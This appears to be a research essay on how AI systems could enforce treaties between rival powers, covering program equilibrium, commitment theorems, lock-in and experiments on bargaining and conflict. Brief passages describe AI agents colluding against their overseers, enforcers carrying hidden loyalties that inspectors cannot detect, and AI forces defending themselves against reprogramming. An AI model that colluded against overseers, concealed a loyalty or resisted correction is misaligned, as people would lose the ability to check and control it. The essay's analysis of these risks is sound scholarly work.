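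Barasz and colleagues show that two FairBots cooperate when they meet, using a result in logic called Löb's theorem. This outcome is not obvious, because each FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and mutual defection looks consistent with their code, as mutual cooperation does. The theorem is that if a formal system can prove that "if there is a proof of a statement, then the statement is true", it can prove the statement itself.

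If there were a proof that both FairBots cooperate, each could find a proof that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate. The formal system can prove this conditional from the two programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both cooperate. Each FairBot finds such a proof and cooperates. This holds even if the FairBots have different code or are written in different programming languages.

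FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, even though it could exploit that program by defecting. A second program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and FairBot but exploits unconditional cooperators.

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) found a way to use simulation without the endless loop. The program cooperates with a small fixed probability, say 5 per cent, and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each level of simulation has a 5 per cent chance of being the last, so the chain ends after 20 levels on average and both cooperate. The program works much like tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's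 last move. However, it cooperates 5 per cent of the time with a program that always defects. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that simulation-based programs, unlike the exact-copy program, treat two opponents alike if they act alike.

All of this assumes that each side can read or run the other's actual program. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this assumption by giving each program only partial information about its opponent, as when outsiders can question an AI model but cannot see its weights. In the paper's Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, greater transparency increased both the amount of cooperation that could survive in equilibrium and the amount that emerged when more successful programs spread at the expense of less successful ones. This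 suggests that even imperfect inspection can be useful. But Duclaux and colleagues worry about AI agents colluding against the people who oversee them, and enforcers that understood each other well might also collude against the governments that built them.

Researchers have begun to test language models in such games, as in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), but these programs are still far from being able to enforce a treaty. Nobody can yet prove what a large neural network will do, as one can with FairBot. The theory also assumes that each player carries out its program's choice. A government could keep its weapons even after its program announced that it had chosen to disarm. To prevent this, the program would need control of the weapons.

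### Many possible deals

If rivals could make any conditional commitment they liked, they could reach many different deals. In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) proved that for any game between two players who each have a finite number of options, there is a set of commitment devices whose equilibria include every outcome, counting lotteries, that gives each player at least the payoff the other could hold it down to. Either player can still choose to play without committing.

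In one example, each spouse in a divorce can hire a flexible or a tough lawyer. A flexible lawyer cooperates only with another flexible lawyer, and a tough one never cooperates. Both spouses can safely hire flexible lawyers, because if one switched to a tough lawyer, the other's lawyer would stop cooperating.

The devices can also settle disputes over things that two sides cannot share. In another game from Kalai and colleagues, each side can fight or give way. If both fight, they get 2 each. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both give way, both get nothing. An even lottery over who gives way would give each side 5 on average, while the best equal result from randomising separately is 3.125 each. To run the lottery, each side submits a secret number between 0 and 1. The device adds the two numbers, drops any whole part, and uses the remainder to pick the winner.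 If either side chooses its number at random, the other cannot influence the result. The loser cannot go back to fighting, because it has already handed its move to the device.

The theorem gives no reason to expect a fair outcome. With suitable devices, the equilibria of the disarmament game include mutual disarmament, worth 3 to each state, and mutual armament, worth 1 to each. They also include an outcome in which State B always disarms and State A keeps its weapons two-thirds of the time, which gives A about 3.67 and B only 1. More commitment power therefore increases the number of deals rivals could keep, but it does not determine which one they make.

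Kalai and colleagues compare this to a buyer and seller in an estate agent's office full of different contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. Talking first makes that fairly likely, but it helps most when they care more about signing something than about which contract they sign. Two great powers choosing between a 70:30 split and a 30:70 split would still face the demand game, and the enforcer would uphold either split equally well.

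Conditional commitments also need careful wording. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices can satisfy both adverts. Their solution is to make each commitment device respond to the other device itself rather than to its final action. They also allow only devices that produce a definite result when paired with any other allowed device.

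Their theorem covers games in which both sides know all the facts. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the approach to private information by letting agents commit to reveal what they know only under certain conditions. This could help prevent wars caused by uncertainty about a rival's strength, since a state might open its records to a trusted AI system if its rival did the same. The state would still have to prove the records were real.

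### How AI systems might commit to each other

Leskelä surveys ways that advanced AI systems could make believable commitments to one another, and judges them by three standards. A good approach should work for many kinds of promise, should not depend on one particular AI design, and should use fewer resources than the resulting deals are worth.

Leskelä thinks modern AI fits poorly with the idea, common in early writing on AI safety, that systems could read each other's code, as in program equilibrium. Training produces a large, messy network, and researchers still cannot fully explain the behaviour of a roundworm with 302 neurons, although they have a complete map of its connections. AI systems trained in different ways might also lack anything like the shared evolutionary history that helps humans judge one another's honesty. Even a system that rebuilt itself to be easy to read could cheat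 by using something it had set up beforehand in the outside world.

If several AI systems jointly built another to check their commitments, no one system could easily bias the checker in secret, but the checker would need enough computing power to stay well ahead of all of them. It might need that much only temporarily if the most valuable commitments came early. A network of trust would require less computing power. If system A can read B because they share components, and B knows C well from past dealings, then A and C might rely on B to vouch for each to the other. Such links would depend heavily on how each system happened to be built.

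Some other commitment devices do not require understanding a complicated mind. A simple automatic mechanism is easier to check, but it cannot handle complicated contracts and can be triggered by mistake. Unusual weather, for example, has contributed to false alarms in nuclear warning systems. An AI system could also send a delegate trained for a single negotiation and let the other side watch the training. But carrying out the resulting deal would probably require a more general system, which would raise the same doubts about honesty again.

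Leskelä finds serious drawbacks in every approach, though some could compensate for one another's weaknesses. The survey also gives a reason to expect promises to be easier to make credible than threats. Checking an AI system's intentions takes effort from both sides, and the target of a threat has little reason to help a blackmailer prove it is real. Simple automatic devices are the exception, because they suit destructive threats and need no help from the target.

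### Designs for rival great powers

Moorhouse suggests several ways to enforce the great-power deal. In one, called balanced growth, the United States and China would expand in step, and each would retaliate if the other grew too fast. This would work only if each side could see what the other has, cared enough about future cooperation, and could not win with a single breach.

The last condition is the most demanding. Suppose that in the yearly disarmament game, where next year's payoffs are worth 0.9 of this year's, a breach has some chance of making the cheater dominant from the following year on. Cheating is worthwhile only when that chance is above 63 per cent if dominance is worth 4 a year, but a 21 per cent chance is enough if it is worth 10. Moorhouse worries that a state might be able to build the decisive technology in secret.

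Balanced growth is easier to keep up if each side can disable the other's AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call their system of sabotage threats Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. States would first use covert means or cyberattacks, with missiles as a last resort. The system needs no signed agreement or trusted enforcer, but states must be able to carry out their threats. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that better surveillance and security could make covert sabotage increasingly infeasible. Deterrence would then depend on missile strikes and be dangerously unstable.

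Other critics doubt that states could tell when to act. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that a rival's progress is harder to observe than Hendrycks and colleagues admit. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, points out a related assumption that there is some level of progress rivals can monitor and interrupt in time. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so it is better to make those threats stable. Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja dismiss trust between rivals without considering how a state might earn it. Sabotage also has a narrower use than an enforcer, because it can stop a rival from getting ahead but would be a clumsy way to make a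 winner hand over half of its gains.

In a second design, each state binds itself. It could put AI systems in charge of retaliation, or give them the means to damage the state's own assets if its government broke the deal. The two states would then inspect each other's systems. Moorhouse admits that inspection might not show what the systems would do, which would bring back Katz's problem of hidden instructions. A state that could secretly retrain its own system could also revoke the commitment.

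A jointly built enforcer would be harder for either side to revoke alone. Moorhouse imagines an impartial military force strong enough to deter a breach and controlled by AI systems that both states designed to uphold the terms. Bribes and threats that could sway human commanders might have no effect on these systems, and both states would have seen how they were made. However, joint design protects both sides equally only if they are about equally skilled. The state with better AI researchers might build in a hidden loyalty to itself that the other state's inspectors could not find.

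The states could also merge some of their functions, so that each depends on the other. Moorhouse's example is the European Union, whose members gradually combined trade policy, competition rules and, in many cases, currencies, partly to make war less thinkable. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose merging AI development. They argue that disarmament is a poor fit for AI, because the same models that have military uses could also cure diseases and create great wealth. Copying a model also takes almost no resources, so the leader could let its rival catch up at once by sharing its models. A promise alone would not be credible, since either state could keep its best model and hand over a worse one.

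Goldstein and Salib propose putting the leading researchers of both countries, and most of both governments' AI investment, into one laboratory. It would train a single base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two states would also split the computing power for running models roughly equally, because a state that could run 10,000 times as many copies would still dominate. As long as the joint laboratory stayed ahead of everyone else, neither state would need to fear a secret rival project. But the states would have to verify that the laboratory was still ahead, because either could use what its researchers learned there in a hidden laboratory. Somebody would also have to enforce the split of computing power.

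A more modest option is to agree on terms for perhaps 20 years and renegotiate near the end. Moorhouse notes that a state that had pulled ahead by then would demand better terms, so the original deal would lose much of its value as insurance. Both states might also race to be stronger when the talks reopened, and that race could end the first deal early.

States could combine these designs, and a deal can be worth making even if it might not last. Suppose that an even split in the great-power example had a 50 per cent chance of collapsing into the original gamble. A state with logarithmic utility would still value the deal at about 700 guaranteed units, compared with 100 for the gamble alone. This assumes that a collapse would leave both states where they started. A state that had given up weapons or shared its technology in the meantime could be much worse off than if it had never signed.

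### What an AI enforcer would add

The clearest advantage of an AI enforcer over an automatic device would be judgement. Suppose a treaty limits the size of data centres, and somebody finds a way to get the same capabilities from a tenth of the hardware. A fixed rule would not cover this. A court might see that the new method defeats the treaty's purpose, but it could take years to rule and have no power over the states involved. An AI enforcer could in principle apply the treaty's purpose to the new case within hours and then act on its ruling.

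An enforcer that uses judgement is harder to check, though. Anyone can predict what the exact-copy program will do, because it has little to decide. An enforcer that can interpret a treaty might favour one side only in cases nobody thought to test. States might therefore want it to apply fixed rules to clear breaches and consult both governments about unclear ones, although consulting them would slow its response.

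An AI enforcer could also match its response to the breach, as Moorhouse suggests. Suppose a state would gain 1 by cheating and the enforcer catches half of all breaches. Any penalty above 2 would then deter cheating. With one false alarm every 50 years, the average loss from mistakes would be 0.06 a year for a penalty of 3, and 2 a year for an automatic response that takes 100 from each side. If the deal is worth 1 a year to each side, the automatic response would do more harm than good. A small penalty is also more believable when the breach is small, since few people would expect a nuclear war over one undeclared data centre.

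Separate AI systems on each side might lose this advantage. If each responded 10 per cent more harshly than the other's last move, the tenth response would be about 2.6 times as severe as the original breach. A single enforcer, or two that followed a common scale of penalties, would avoid this escalation.

The largest gain would come from being able to inspect the enforcer's goals. No government can read a foreign leader's mind, but both sides could examine an AI system's weights. If they could predict the system's behaviour from them, an AI enforcer would combine the openness of Tennenholtz's programs with the judgement of a court. Researchers cannot yet make such predictions reliably.

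Checking that two copies of an AI are identical is much easier than understanding how the AI will behave. Two states could each run a copy of the same enforcer and confirm that the weights matched, which is Tennenholtz's exact-copy test applied to a program both had agreed on. Each would then know that the other had not altered its copy. But neither would know whether the system would keep the treaty, and each could still feed its own copy false information.

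## Whether a binding settlement would become permanent

An enforcer that could hold two rivals to a deal for ten years might also be able to do so for ten thousand years. Whether the rivals would want that depends largely on what the weaker side fears and how long that danger will last.

In the earlier war example, with a discount factor of 0.9, the declining state can expect 4 from fighting today. If it waits, its rival will leave it only 0.1 of the territory's yield of 1 per period, which is worth 1 in total. Suppose an enforcer holds the rising state to a deal that gives the declining state 0.6 per period for n periods, after which the rising state takes its 0.9. To the declining state, this deal is worth

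6(1 − 0.9ⁿ) + 0.9ⁿ.

The 6 is the value of receiving 0.6 forever, and 1 − 0.9ⁿ is the fraction of that value received before the deal expires. The last term is the value of what the declining state gets afterwards. The total reaches 4 once 0.9ⁿ falls to 0.4, so the deal has to bind for at least 9 periods. If the rising state would take everything after expiry, the last term is zero and the deal has to bind for at least 11.

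A more generous deal can be shorter, and a less generous one has to be longer.

| Declining state's share during the deal | Periods needed if it gets 0.1 per period after expiry | Periods needed if it gets nothing after expiry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the whole yield) | 4 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 7 |
| 0.6 | 9 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 16 |
| 0.45 | 19 | 21 |
| 0.4 | for ever | for ever |

Every deal in the table is worth between 4 and about 4.3 to the declining state. The rest of the 10 goes to the rising state, which would get only 4 by fighting. Therefore, neither side has much reason to prefer the permanent deal to the four-period one. Permanence is necessary only if the declining state's share is the smallest it could accept.

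### Patience and the danger at expiry

The required term grows quickly as states become more patient. If the discount factor rises from 0.9 to 0.99, and each side's losses from war stay at a tenth of the prize, the term rises from 11 periods to about 110. At 0.999 it is about 1,100. A state that did not discount the future at all, and expected to get nothing after expiry, could not accept any expiry date, because an endless loss would outweigh any finite gain.

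Elected governments often seem much less patient than this, but advanced AI might change that. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill points out that if new technology let people live indefinitely, those in power would have more reason to protect their position, since they would enjoy it for much longer. Finnveden and colleagues, also writing for Forethought, consider people who want as many resources as possible to go to good uses and care about the distant future as much as the present. Such people would think it critical to secure long-term stability.

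How long the agreement must last also depends on how much harm the rising state would do when it expired. Suppose that harm equaled the value of the whole territory. The deal at 0.6 would then have to last 20 periods. Ten times as much harm would less than double the required term, to 38 periods, because heavy discounting makes even a catastrophe unimportant if it is far enough away. With lighter discounting, at a discount factor of 0.99, the same tenfold harm would require a term of nearly 400 periods.

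Shulman and Armstrong (2011) gave a reason to expect the danger to be severe with AI. Other states can punish a nuclear treaty violation after it happens, but a state that secretly set off an intelligence explosion might become strong enough to withstand any later sanctions. A treaty that expired while such an explosion was still possible would leave the weaker side exposed to the threat it had signed the treaty to avoid.

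That danger might not last forever. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman said an international deal to regulate the pace of progress around the time when AI fully automates AI research might be best. He argued that having two years for safety work in that phase instead of two months could make an enormous difference. A treaty for this purpose might need to bind for only a few years. Its parties could also tie its end to an event instead of a date, such as a joint finding that neither side could still gain a decisive lead by surprise.

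However, a treaty can end safely without reopening what it settled. MacAskill notes that defence might become much easier than attack, especially between star systems, so whoever held territory at that point could keep it indefinitely. The parties would then no longer need the treaty and could let it lapse, but the division of territory it had protected would remain.

### Whether a temporary deal would stay temporary

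The war example shows how wasteful the race before expiry that Moorhouse worries about could be. Whoever is stronger at expiry gets 9 and the other side gets 1 from then on. If either side could win, they might together spend up to 8 competing for the difference, as bidders do in the standard model of a contest. If they spent the full 8, a deal lasting n periods would leave them with a total of 10 − 8 × 0.9ⁿ, measured at signing. War leaves them with 8, so no deal shorter than 14 periods could make both better off, however they divided the yield. Even a 14-period deal would work only with an almost even split.

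The prospect of a race is thus a reason to choose a longer term, but the parties could avoid one in other ways. They could reopen only part of the deal at a time, or let the old terms continue until they agreed on new ones. They could also keep the ban on arming during the talks. A stable country works roughly this way, since its parliament can rewrite the tax code without suspending the law against private armies. But a deal that let its allocation of resources change and kept its ban on force indefinitely would already be permanent in one important respect.

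#### Extending a short deal step by step

MacAskill describes how a short period of control could grow into a permanent one. A world government that could at first secure its power for only 10 years might use them to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure the following 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks it may already be possible, because AI capable of enforcing institutions could arrive before a short period of entrenchment ran out. He thinks even the American founders might have achieved it, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds the founders' liberal values into AI-enforced institutions.

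Whether such a process lasts forever depends on how fast the risk of losing control falls. If the government has a 10 per cent chance of losing power in the first term and that chance halves with each new term, it has about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power. If the risk stays at 10 per cent per term, the government will almost certainly fall eventually, though it has a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten terms, a total of 10,230 years.

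In MacAskill's example, a single government wants to extend its own rule, whereas extending a treaty between two rivals requires both to sign. Under the deal at 0.6, the rising state gets 0.4 per period and expects 0.9 after expiry, so it would refuse to renew on the same terms. A temporary treaty would more easily become permanent if both governments benefited from it at the expense of people outside the talks.

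Finnveden and colleagues add that setting up central enforcement of international agreements and rebuilding governments so that inspectors could continually check the most important AI systems would take a great deal of effort. But a society that had already done this for other reasons might need little more effort to make its institutions last ten or a hundred times as long. They allow that other drawbacks could grow instead. They also think people might start early, partly because AI could speed up wars and political upheavals so much that today's leaders would need far more stable institutions just to stay in power, or even alive, for a normal lifetime.

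Small agreements might lead to larger ones in a similar way. Two states that agreed to limit their data centres would have to train inspectors and build shared monitoring systems, which they could then use to enforce limits on missiles or a division of resources in space. If both preferred a permanent balance of power to repeated challenges, they might keep adding to the agreement until little was left to negotiate. But easier enforcement does not give both states a reason to settle everything. A state that expects to grow stronger wants to delay the next round of talks, so it might agree only to the limit on data centres.

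#### Chances of getting in and out

Over a very long period, society could settle into a permanent state even if nobody planned for it. Finnveden and colleagues point out that if society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will almost certainly end up in one. If that chance is 0.5 per cent, for example, the probability is 63 per cent within 200 years and 92 per cent within 500.

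This argument assumes that the world never leaves the stable state. If the world had a 1 per cent chance each year of entering a binding settlement and a 1 per cent chance of leaving it, in the long run it would spend half its time in one. If the chance of leaving were 0.1 per cent, it would spend about 91 per cent of its time in one, although each settlement would last only 1,000 years on average. The world could therefore spend most of its future under long-lived settlements even if none of them was permanent.

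In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a reply to an earlier book by MacAskill, the economist Robin Hanson objected that MacAskill had conflated two ways in which values might stop changing. A lasting power with fixed values might take over and suppress every alternative, or competition might gradually favour whichever values spread best. The distinction matters here because a treaty between two great powers would restrain competition between them without ending it everywhere. If the treaty slowed its members' growth, a country outside it could eventually overtake them. To make their arrangement permanent, the members would have to control outsiders as well as keep their promises to each other.

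### Ending a deal by mutual consent

The parties could instead leave out an expiry date and allow changes only by mutual consent. The declining state could then veto any change, which could make some terms permanent in practice. Suppose it has a lasting right to 0.6 per period. Each extra unit for the rising state would mean one less for the declining state, so no change in the division could please both. The rising state could offer to buy back part of the yield, but it would have to pay the full value. A consent clause therefore lets the parties correct terms that harm both of them, but leaves in place terms that one of them likes.

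If every party has a veto, amendments get harder to pass as the number of parties grows. Suppose each of 20 states has an independent 95 per cent chance of supporting a sensible amendment. The chance that all 20 support it is only 36 per cent, but the chance that at least 15 do is more than 99.9 per cent. In the interview, Shulman favoured requiring supermajorities both to set and to change the rules that govern powerful AI systems. A supermajority rule would work better for a world treaty than for a deal between two rivals, who would each want a veto. It would also protect a state less than a veto would if most of the others united against it.

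Allowing changes by mutual consent can weaken one promise, the promise to punish cheating. Suppose a state gains 2 units by cheating, and the enforcer is meant to respond by destroying 3 units of each side's property. After the breach, both states would be better off if they cancelled the penalty. If they can cancel it, the cheater keeps its 2 units, so the threat doesn't deter cheating. The parties could avoid this by making the cheater hand over the 3 units to its victim, who would have no reason to give them up. Alternatively, they could prohibit waiving penalties for past breaches but allow all future terms to be amended.

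#### Would the enforcer accept the change?

Mutual consent is useful only if the enforcer obeys it. Shulman observed that an agreement to ban certain weapons has to include a system that stops any attempt to break it. He also argued that it would not be enough for AI security forces to refuse illegal orders if somebody could then illegally reprogram them. They would have to defend themselves against tampering, and so would need to distinguish it from a lawful amendment.

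An AI enforcer asked to accept an amendment would have to decide whose signature counted, which may be difficult in a crisis. Shulman mentioned Latin American countries in which the president and the congress claimed authority over each other, the supreme court took a side or split, and the army ended up choosing the winner. The enforcer would have a similar problem if a party broke up, as the Soviet Union did in 1991. If it recognised no successor, nobody could ever consent on that party's behalf, and a binding agreement that could have been amended by mutual consent would become irreversible by accident.

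The methods for keeping an enforcer's goals stable could also make it less willing to change. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a very cautious institution could keep its AI systems away from any input that might shift their values and, in the extreme, stop progress in philosophy altogether. An enforcer protected this way might never encounter an argument showing that its terms were a mistake. The human signatories would have to notice the mistake themselves, and they might be relying on AI advisers protected the same way.

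#### How Ethereum's users undid a theft

People have already undone a rule that was supposed to be beyond anyone's control. Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared record maintained by thousands of computers, and it can run programs that move money automatically. One of these was The DAO, an investment fund launched in 2016. Under its terms, the code overrode any description of what the code was meant to do.

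In June 2016, someone exploited a flaw in the code to take about 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth roughly $50 million. No investor, developer or court could order the program to return it. But a delay in the code kept the attacker from spending the ether for several weeks. In that time, Ethereum's developers wrote new software that moved it to where the investors could reclaim it, and in July most of the network switched to the new version. A minority objected that this broke the promise the system was built on. They kept running the old version, now called Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed.

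The fund's rules were binding, since no single person could break them, but they were not irreversible, because the computers' owners could agree to run something else. Even so, when an accident in November 2017 froze more than 500,000 ether in wallets that used software from the company Parity, Ethereum's users did not change the system again to recover it.

An AI enforcer would differ from Ethereum in two ways that favour permanence. First, it might control the machines it ran on and have weapons to defend them, so its users could not simply switch to other software. Second, rivals could not each keep their own version of a disputed territory, as people who disagreed about The DAO could with Ethereum's record. Governments that wanted to remain able to switch, as Ethereum's users were, would need to keep some joint physical control over the enforcer, such as a shutdown that required both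 of them to act.

### What to fix and what to leave open

The ability to change terms is valuable because the parties will learn things after signing. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) examines this issue for a person who expects to be tempted to overspend, but also expects to learn things that could make spending worthwhile. Committing to an exact amount of saving would prevent them from acting on what they learn, but without any commitment they would give in to temptation. In the paper's model, the best plan always includes a minimum level of saving.

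Halac and Yared apply a similar model to governments that tend to overspend. A fiscal constitution cannot specify the right policy for every shock, so some discretion may be best. Ambrus and Egorov's *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"* corrects two of the 2006 results and shows that the best arrangement can include "money burning", a penalty that destroys value without benefiting anyone.

These models concern a temptation within one person or government rather than a threat from a rival, but the idea of a minimum applies to both. In the war example, the declining state needs a guarantee of 0.4 per period for ever. The two states could make that guarantee permanent and leave everything else open, including who governs the territory, what they use it for and how they share any increase in its yield.

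Extending the example shows how much the ability to amend could be worth. Suppose that in each period there is a 5 per cent chance that circumstances change and make the terms obsolete, which permanently halves the yield unless the states amend them. If nobody can change the terms, the territory is worth about 8.45 to the two states together instead of 10. That loss is more than three-quarters of the 2 units they gained by avoiding war. If the chance of obsolescence is above about 7.4 per cent per period, an irreversible deal is worth less to them in total than fighting.

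The table compares the arrangements. It assumes that the states can amend the fixed-term deals while they last, and that amending costs nothing.

| Arrangement | Total value to the two states |
|---|---|
| War now | 8 |
| Deal for 14 periods, then an all-out race | 8.2 |
| Deal for 30 periods, then an all-out race | 9.7 |
| Permanent deal that nobody can amend | 8.45 |
| Permanent deal that both can amend together | 10 |

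On these figures, the two states would do best with a deal that has no expiry date but can be changed by agreement. Its advantage over a fixed term comes entirely from avoiding the race at expiry, so it would shrink if the race were milder. Real amendments also take time and bargaining, and one side may demand a reward for agreeing to a change that helps both. If bargaining often failed, the permanent deal would lose some of its value, and a fixed term might be better because it would eventually force the parties to reconsider the deal.

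An expiry date can also make an agreement easier to sign. In his Forethought essay, Moorhouse notes that governments may not know how their own values will change, especially if leaders do not fully understand or trust the advice they get from AI. He cites the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which let members call for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. He thinks the review clause may have made the treaty possible. The treaty stayed in force after the 30 years, and no member has called for a review.

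### Leaders who sign for everyone else

The analysis so far treats each state as a single actor with one set of interests. But a few leaders would negotiate the deal, and it would bind citizens who had no say and governments not yet in office. The leaders may therefore ignore much of the loss from making it irreversible. In the obsolescence example, permanent terms lose 1.55 units of value, but only about 0.17 of that loss falls in the first five periods. A leader who expected to leave office by then, and cared only about what happened before leaving, would have little reason to insist on an amendment clause.

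Some leaders might prefer a treaty that could not be amended even if both states agreed. A president who expects the opposition to win the next election may worry less about the rival state than about a successor who would accept different terms. An irreversible treaty would prevent that successor from agreeing to a change. The rival state does not need this protection, because it could already veto any change that required mutual consent. So if two governments proposed an irreversible treaty, they would more likely be trying to bind their successors than to protect themselves from each other.

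AI could make it easier for leaders to do this. Shulman pointed out that coups often depend on soldiers and officials who could refuse to take part, and that AI systems could replace many of them. If the AI systems were loyal to the leaders personally, two leaders could agree to keep each other in power and ignore everyone else's objections. Shulman wants AI security forces to refuse to take part in coups and to follow rules that several political factions have examined and approved.

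He also suggested holding elections more often if technological change speeds up tenfold or a hundredfold, since a single term might then contain decades' worth of change. He admitted that people would strongly resist such reforms. Without them, a government elected on ordinary issues could sign an agreement that shaped the next several centuries, and voters could not judge it until the enforcer was in place.

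Even a genuine amendment clause might not help future generations. MacAskill expects that the rulers of a dictatorship with advanced AI could design their subjects, most of whom might be AI systems, to support the regime. The rulers would not need surveillance or force if nobody wanted to rebel. If the successors of two signatories were designed in the same way, they could keep the power to amend the treaty but never want to use it, which would still be lock-in as Finnveden and colleagues define it.

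### When permanence would sustain itself

The terms of a settlement can become permanent even if neither side intends this. They will last if, at every later date, everyone who could end or change them does better by keeping them. To see when this holds, suppose the two states sign an open-ended deal that splits the yield equally and lets them amend it together.

The deal is worth 5 to the declining state, which could expect only 1 without it, so that state will veto any proposal to end the deal for as long as its rival remains much stronger. The rising state also gets 5 but could get 9 without the deal, so it will break the deal if it can. If a failed attempt would lose the cheater its whole share, the enforcer needs a better than 44 per cent chance of stopping the attempt to deter cheating. When the split is 0.6 to 0.4 in favour of the declining state, the rising state has less to lose,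 and the enforcer needs a better than 56 per cent chance.

The two states would still agree to amendments that helped both, such as replacing obsolete rules about how to use the territory, but not to a new division of it, since any gain for one would be a loss for the other. The division is therefore the part of the settlement most likely to last, and it would reflect how strong each side was when they signed.

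Outsiders could still overturn the settlement by growing stronger than its members, and the enforcer itself could fail. A constant 0.1 per cent chance of failure each year would leave the settlement with a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century but only a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. To make it last indefinitely, somebody would have to keep reducing that risk, and a state that found the terms unfair might prefer to let the enforcer decay.

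Lock-in would also become less stable if the weaker state caught up. Suppose it grew strong enough to secure 0.5 per period on its own. It would then lose nothing if the deal ended, so it would no longer have a reason to block that. Its rival could by then expect no more than 0.5 either, and the two might abandon the enforcer to save the cost of running it. They would keep it if they feared that ending the deal would start a new race. Each would then remain bound mainly because it could not be sure how the other would behave without the deal.

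## Experiments with people and language models

The calculations so far assume that rivals weigh future gains and losses much as the theory describes. Economists and political scientists have tested parts of the theory by paying volunteers to play simplified versions of its games, and computer scientists have since had language models play them.

### Fighting before the other side gets stronger

*The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley 2011) tested Fearon's account of preventive war on 72 students. In each period, player A offered player B a share of a resource worth $1. If B refused, each paid 20 cents and a lottery gave one of them the whole resource for the rest of the game. B had a 70 per cent chance of winning the lottery in the first period but only 30 per cent after that, so B was the declining power. The game had a 30 per cent chance of continuing after each period for half the students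 and a 70 per cent chance for the other half.

In theory, B should accept an offer of 73 cents in the short game and refuse any first offer in the long one, because A has more time in the long game to exploit its strength. But the first time through, the students refused about 55 per cent of first offers in both versions. The second time, they refused 63 per cent in the long game and 51 per cent in the short one, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

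Many refusals in the short game happened simply because A offered too little (63 cents on average). B refused 61 per cent of offers of 70 cents or more in the long game and 35 per cent in the short one, a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance. So a longer future did make conflict more common, whereas it usually helps cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. But power shifted against B in both versions, so the experiment measures how the length of the future changes the effect of a shift, not how much conflict the shift causes by itself.

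*Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) studied a conflict that can arise without a shift in power. In each round, two equally strong players split a prize of 100 points equally, but each has to spend 30 points on arms, so peace leaves each with 20. Either can start a fight, which destroys 30 points in the first round. The winner then takes the whole prize in every later round and no longer needs arms, while the loser gets nothing. Each of the 72 students made this choice 12 or 24 times, with a new partner each time.

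| Chance of another round | Expected points from sharing | Expected points from a fight | Choices to fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 5 | 27% |
| 50% | 40 | 55 | 63% |
| 75% | 80 | 155 | 66% |

The students fought more when fighting was worth more than peace, although about a third still chose peace when a fight was worth nearly twice as much. Either player could start a fight alone, so if partners chose independently, about 88 per cent of pairs would have fought in the longest game.

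The players' motive for fighting resembles Eisenhower's worry that deterring the Soviet Union for ever might cost more than a war. An enforcer could have removed that motive by making a deal to disarm binding. Each player would then have had 50 points per round, or 200 in the longest game, compared with 155 from fighting. McBride and Skaperdas left out binding deals because they wanted to study rivals who cannot make long-term contracts about arms.

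Their result may overstate the danger, because a fight in their game destroys the same amount however heavily the players are armed. *The Costs of Conflict* argues that cooperation is more likely if bigger arsenals do more damage, as they usually do in real wars. In *Why Go to Court?*, McBride, Skaperdas and Tsai (2014) use similar reasoning to explain why two sides that agree on the facts may still go to trial, even when a court can enforce any settlement.

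### Choosing to be bound

People often dislike the idea of an enforcer until they have seen one work. In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006), Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach had 84 people play 30 rounds of a public goods game. Each player could put money into a common pot, which the experimenter increased and divided equally among the group. The group earned the most if everyone paid in, but each player earned more by keeping their own money. Before each round, players chose between a group whose members could pay to punish one another and a group with no punishment.

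Only about a third chose the group with punishment at first. By the end, more than 90 per cent had moved there and were contributing nearly everything they had. But they could leave before every round, so the experiment is good evidence that people will accept penalties they can walk away from, and little evidence of whether they would accept permanent ones.

In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009), people in groups of four first decided whether to join an organisation that would penalise any of its members who did not contribute in full. The organisation was set up only if those who had volunteered then voted for it unanimously. The option of forming an organisation raised contributions and left groups better off on average.

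Many attempts to form an organisation failed, however, usually because the volunteers voted it down when somebody outside could profit from their contributions without contributing. In theory, three players should go ahead without the fourth as long as the three still gain. AI companies or states that wanted to slow down together could run into the same resentment if one important rival refused to join, even when a partial agreement would leave all its members better off.

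### Bargaining with the power to commit

Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer's *Bargaining and Reputation* (2015) tested a theory in which some bargainers are obstinate and never reduce their demands, so others can gain by pretending to be obstinate too. When the experimenters introduced players who held out for fixed shares, the human participants imitated their demands. The participants also made aggressive demands more often, and stayed in costly standoffs longer, than the theory predicts.

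Chlass and Miettinen studied commitments that were certain to hold, using a variant of the ultimatum game. In the ordinary game, a proposer offers a split and the responder can only accept it or leave both with nothing. They let the responder bind herself beforehand to refuse anything below a chosen amount, which gave her the same incentives a proposer normally has. Responders used this power, but they demanded less for themselves than proposers did.

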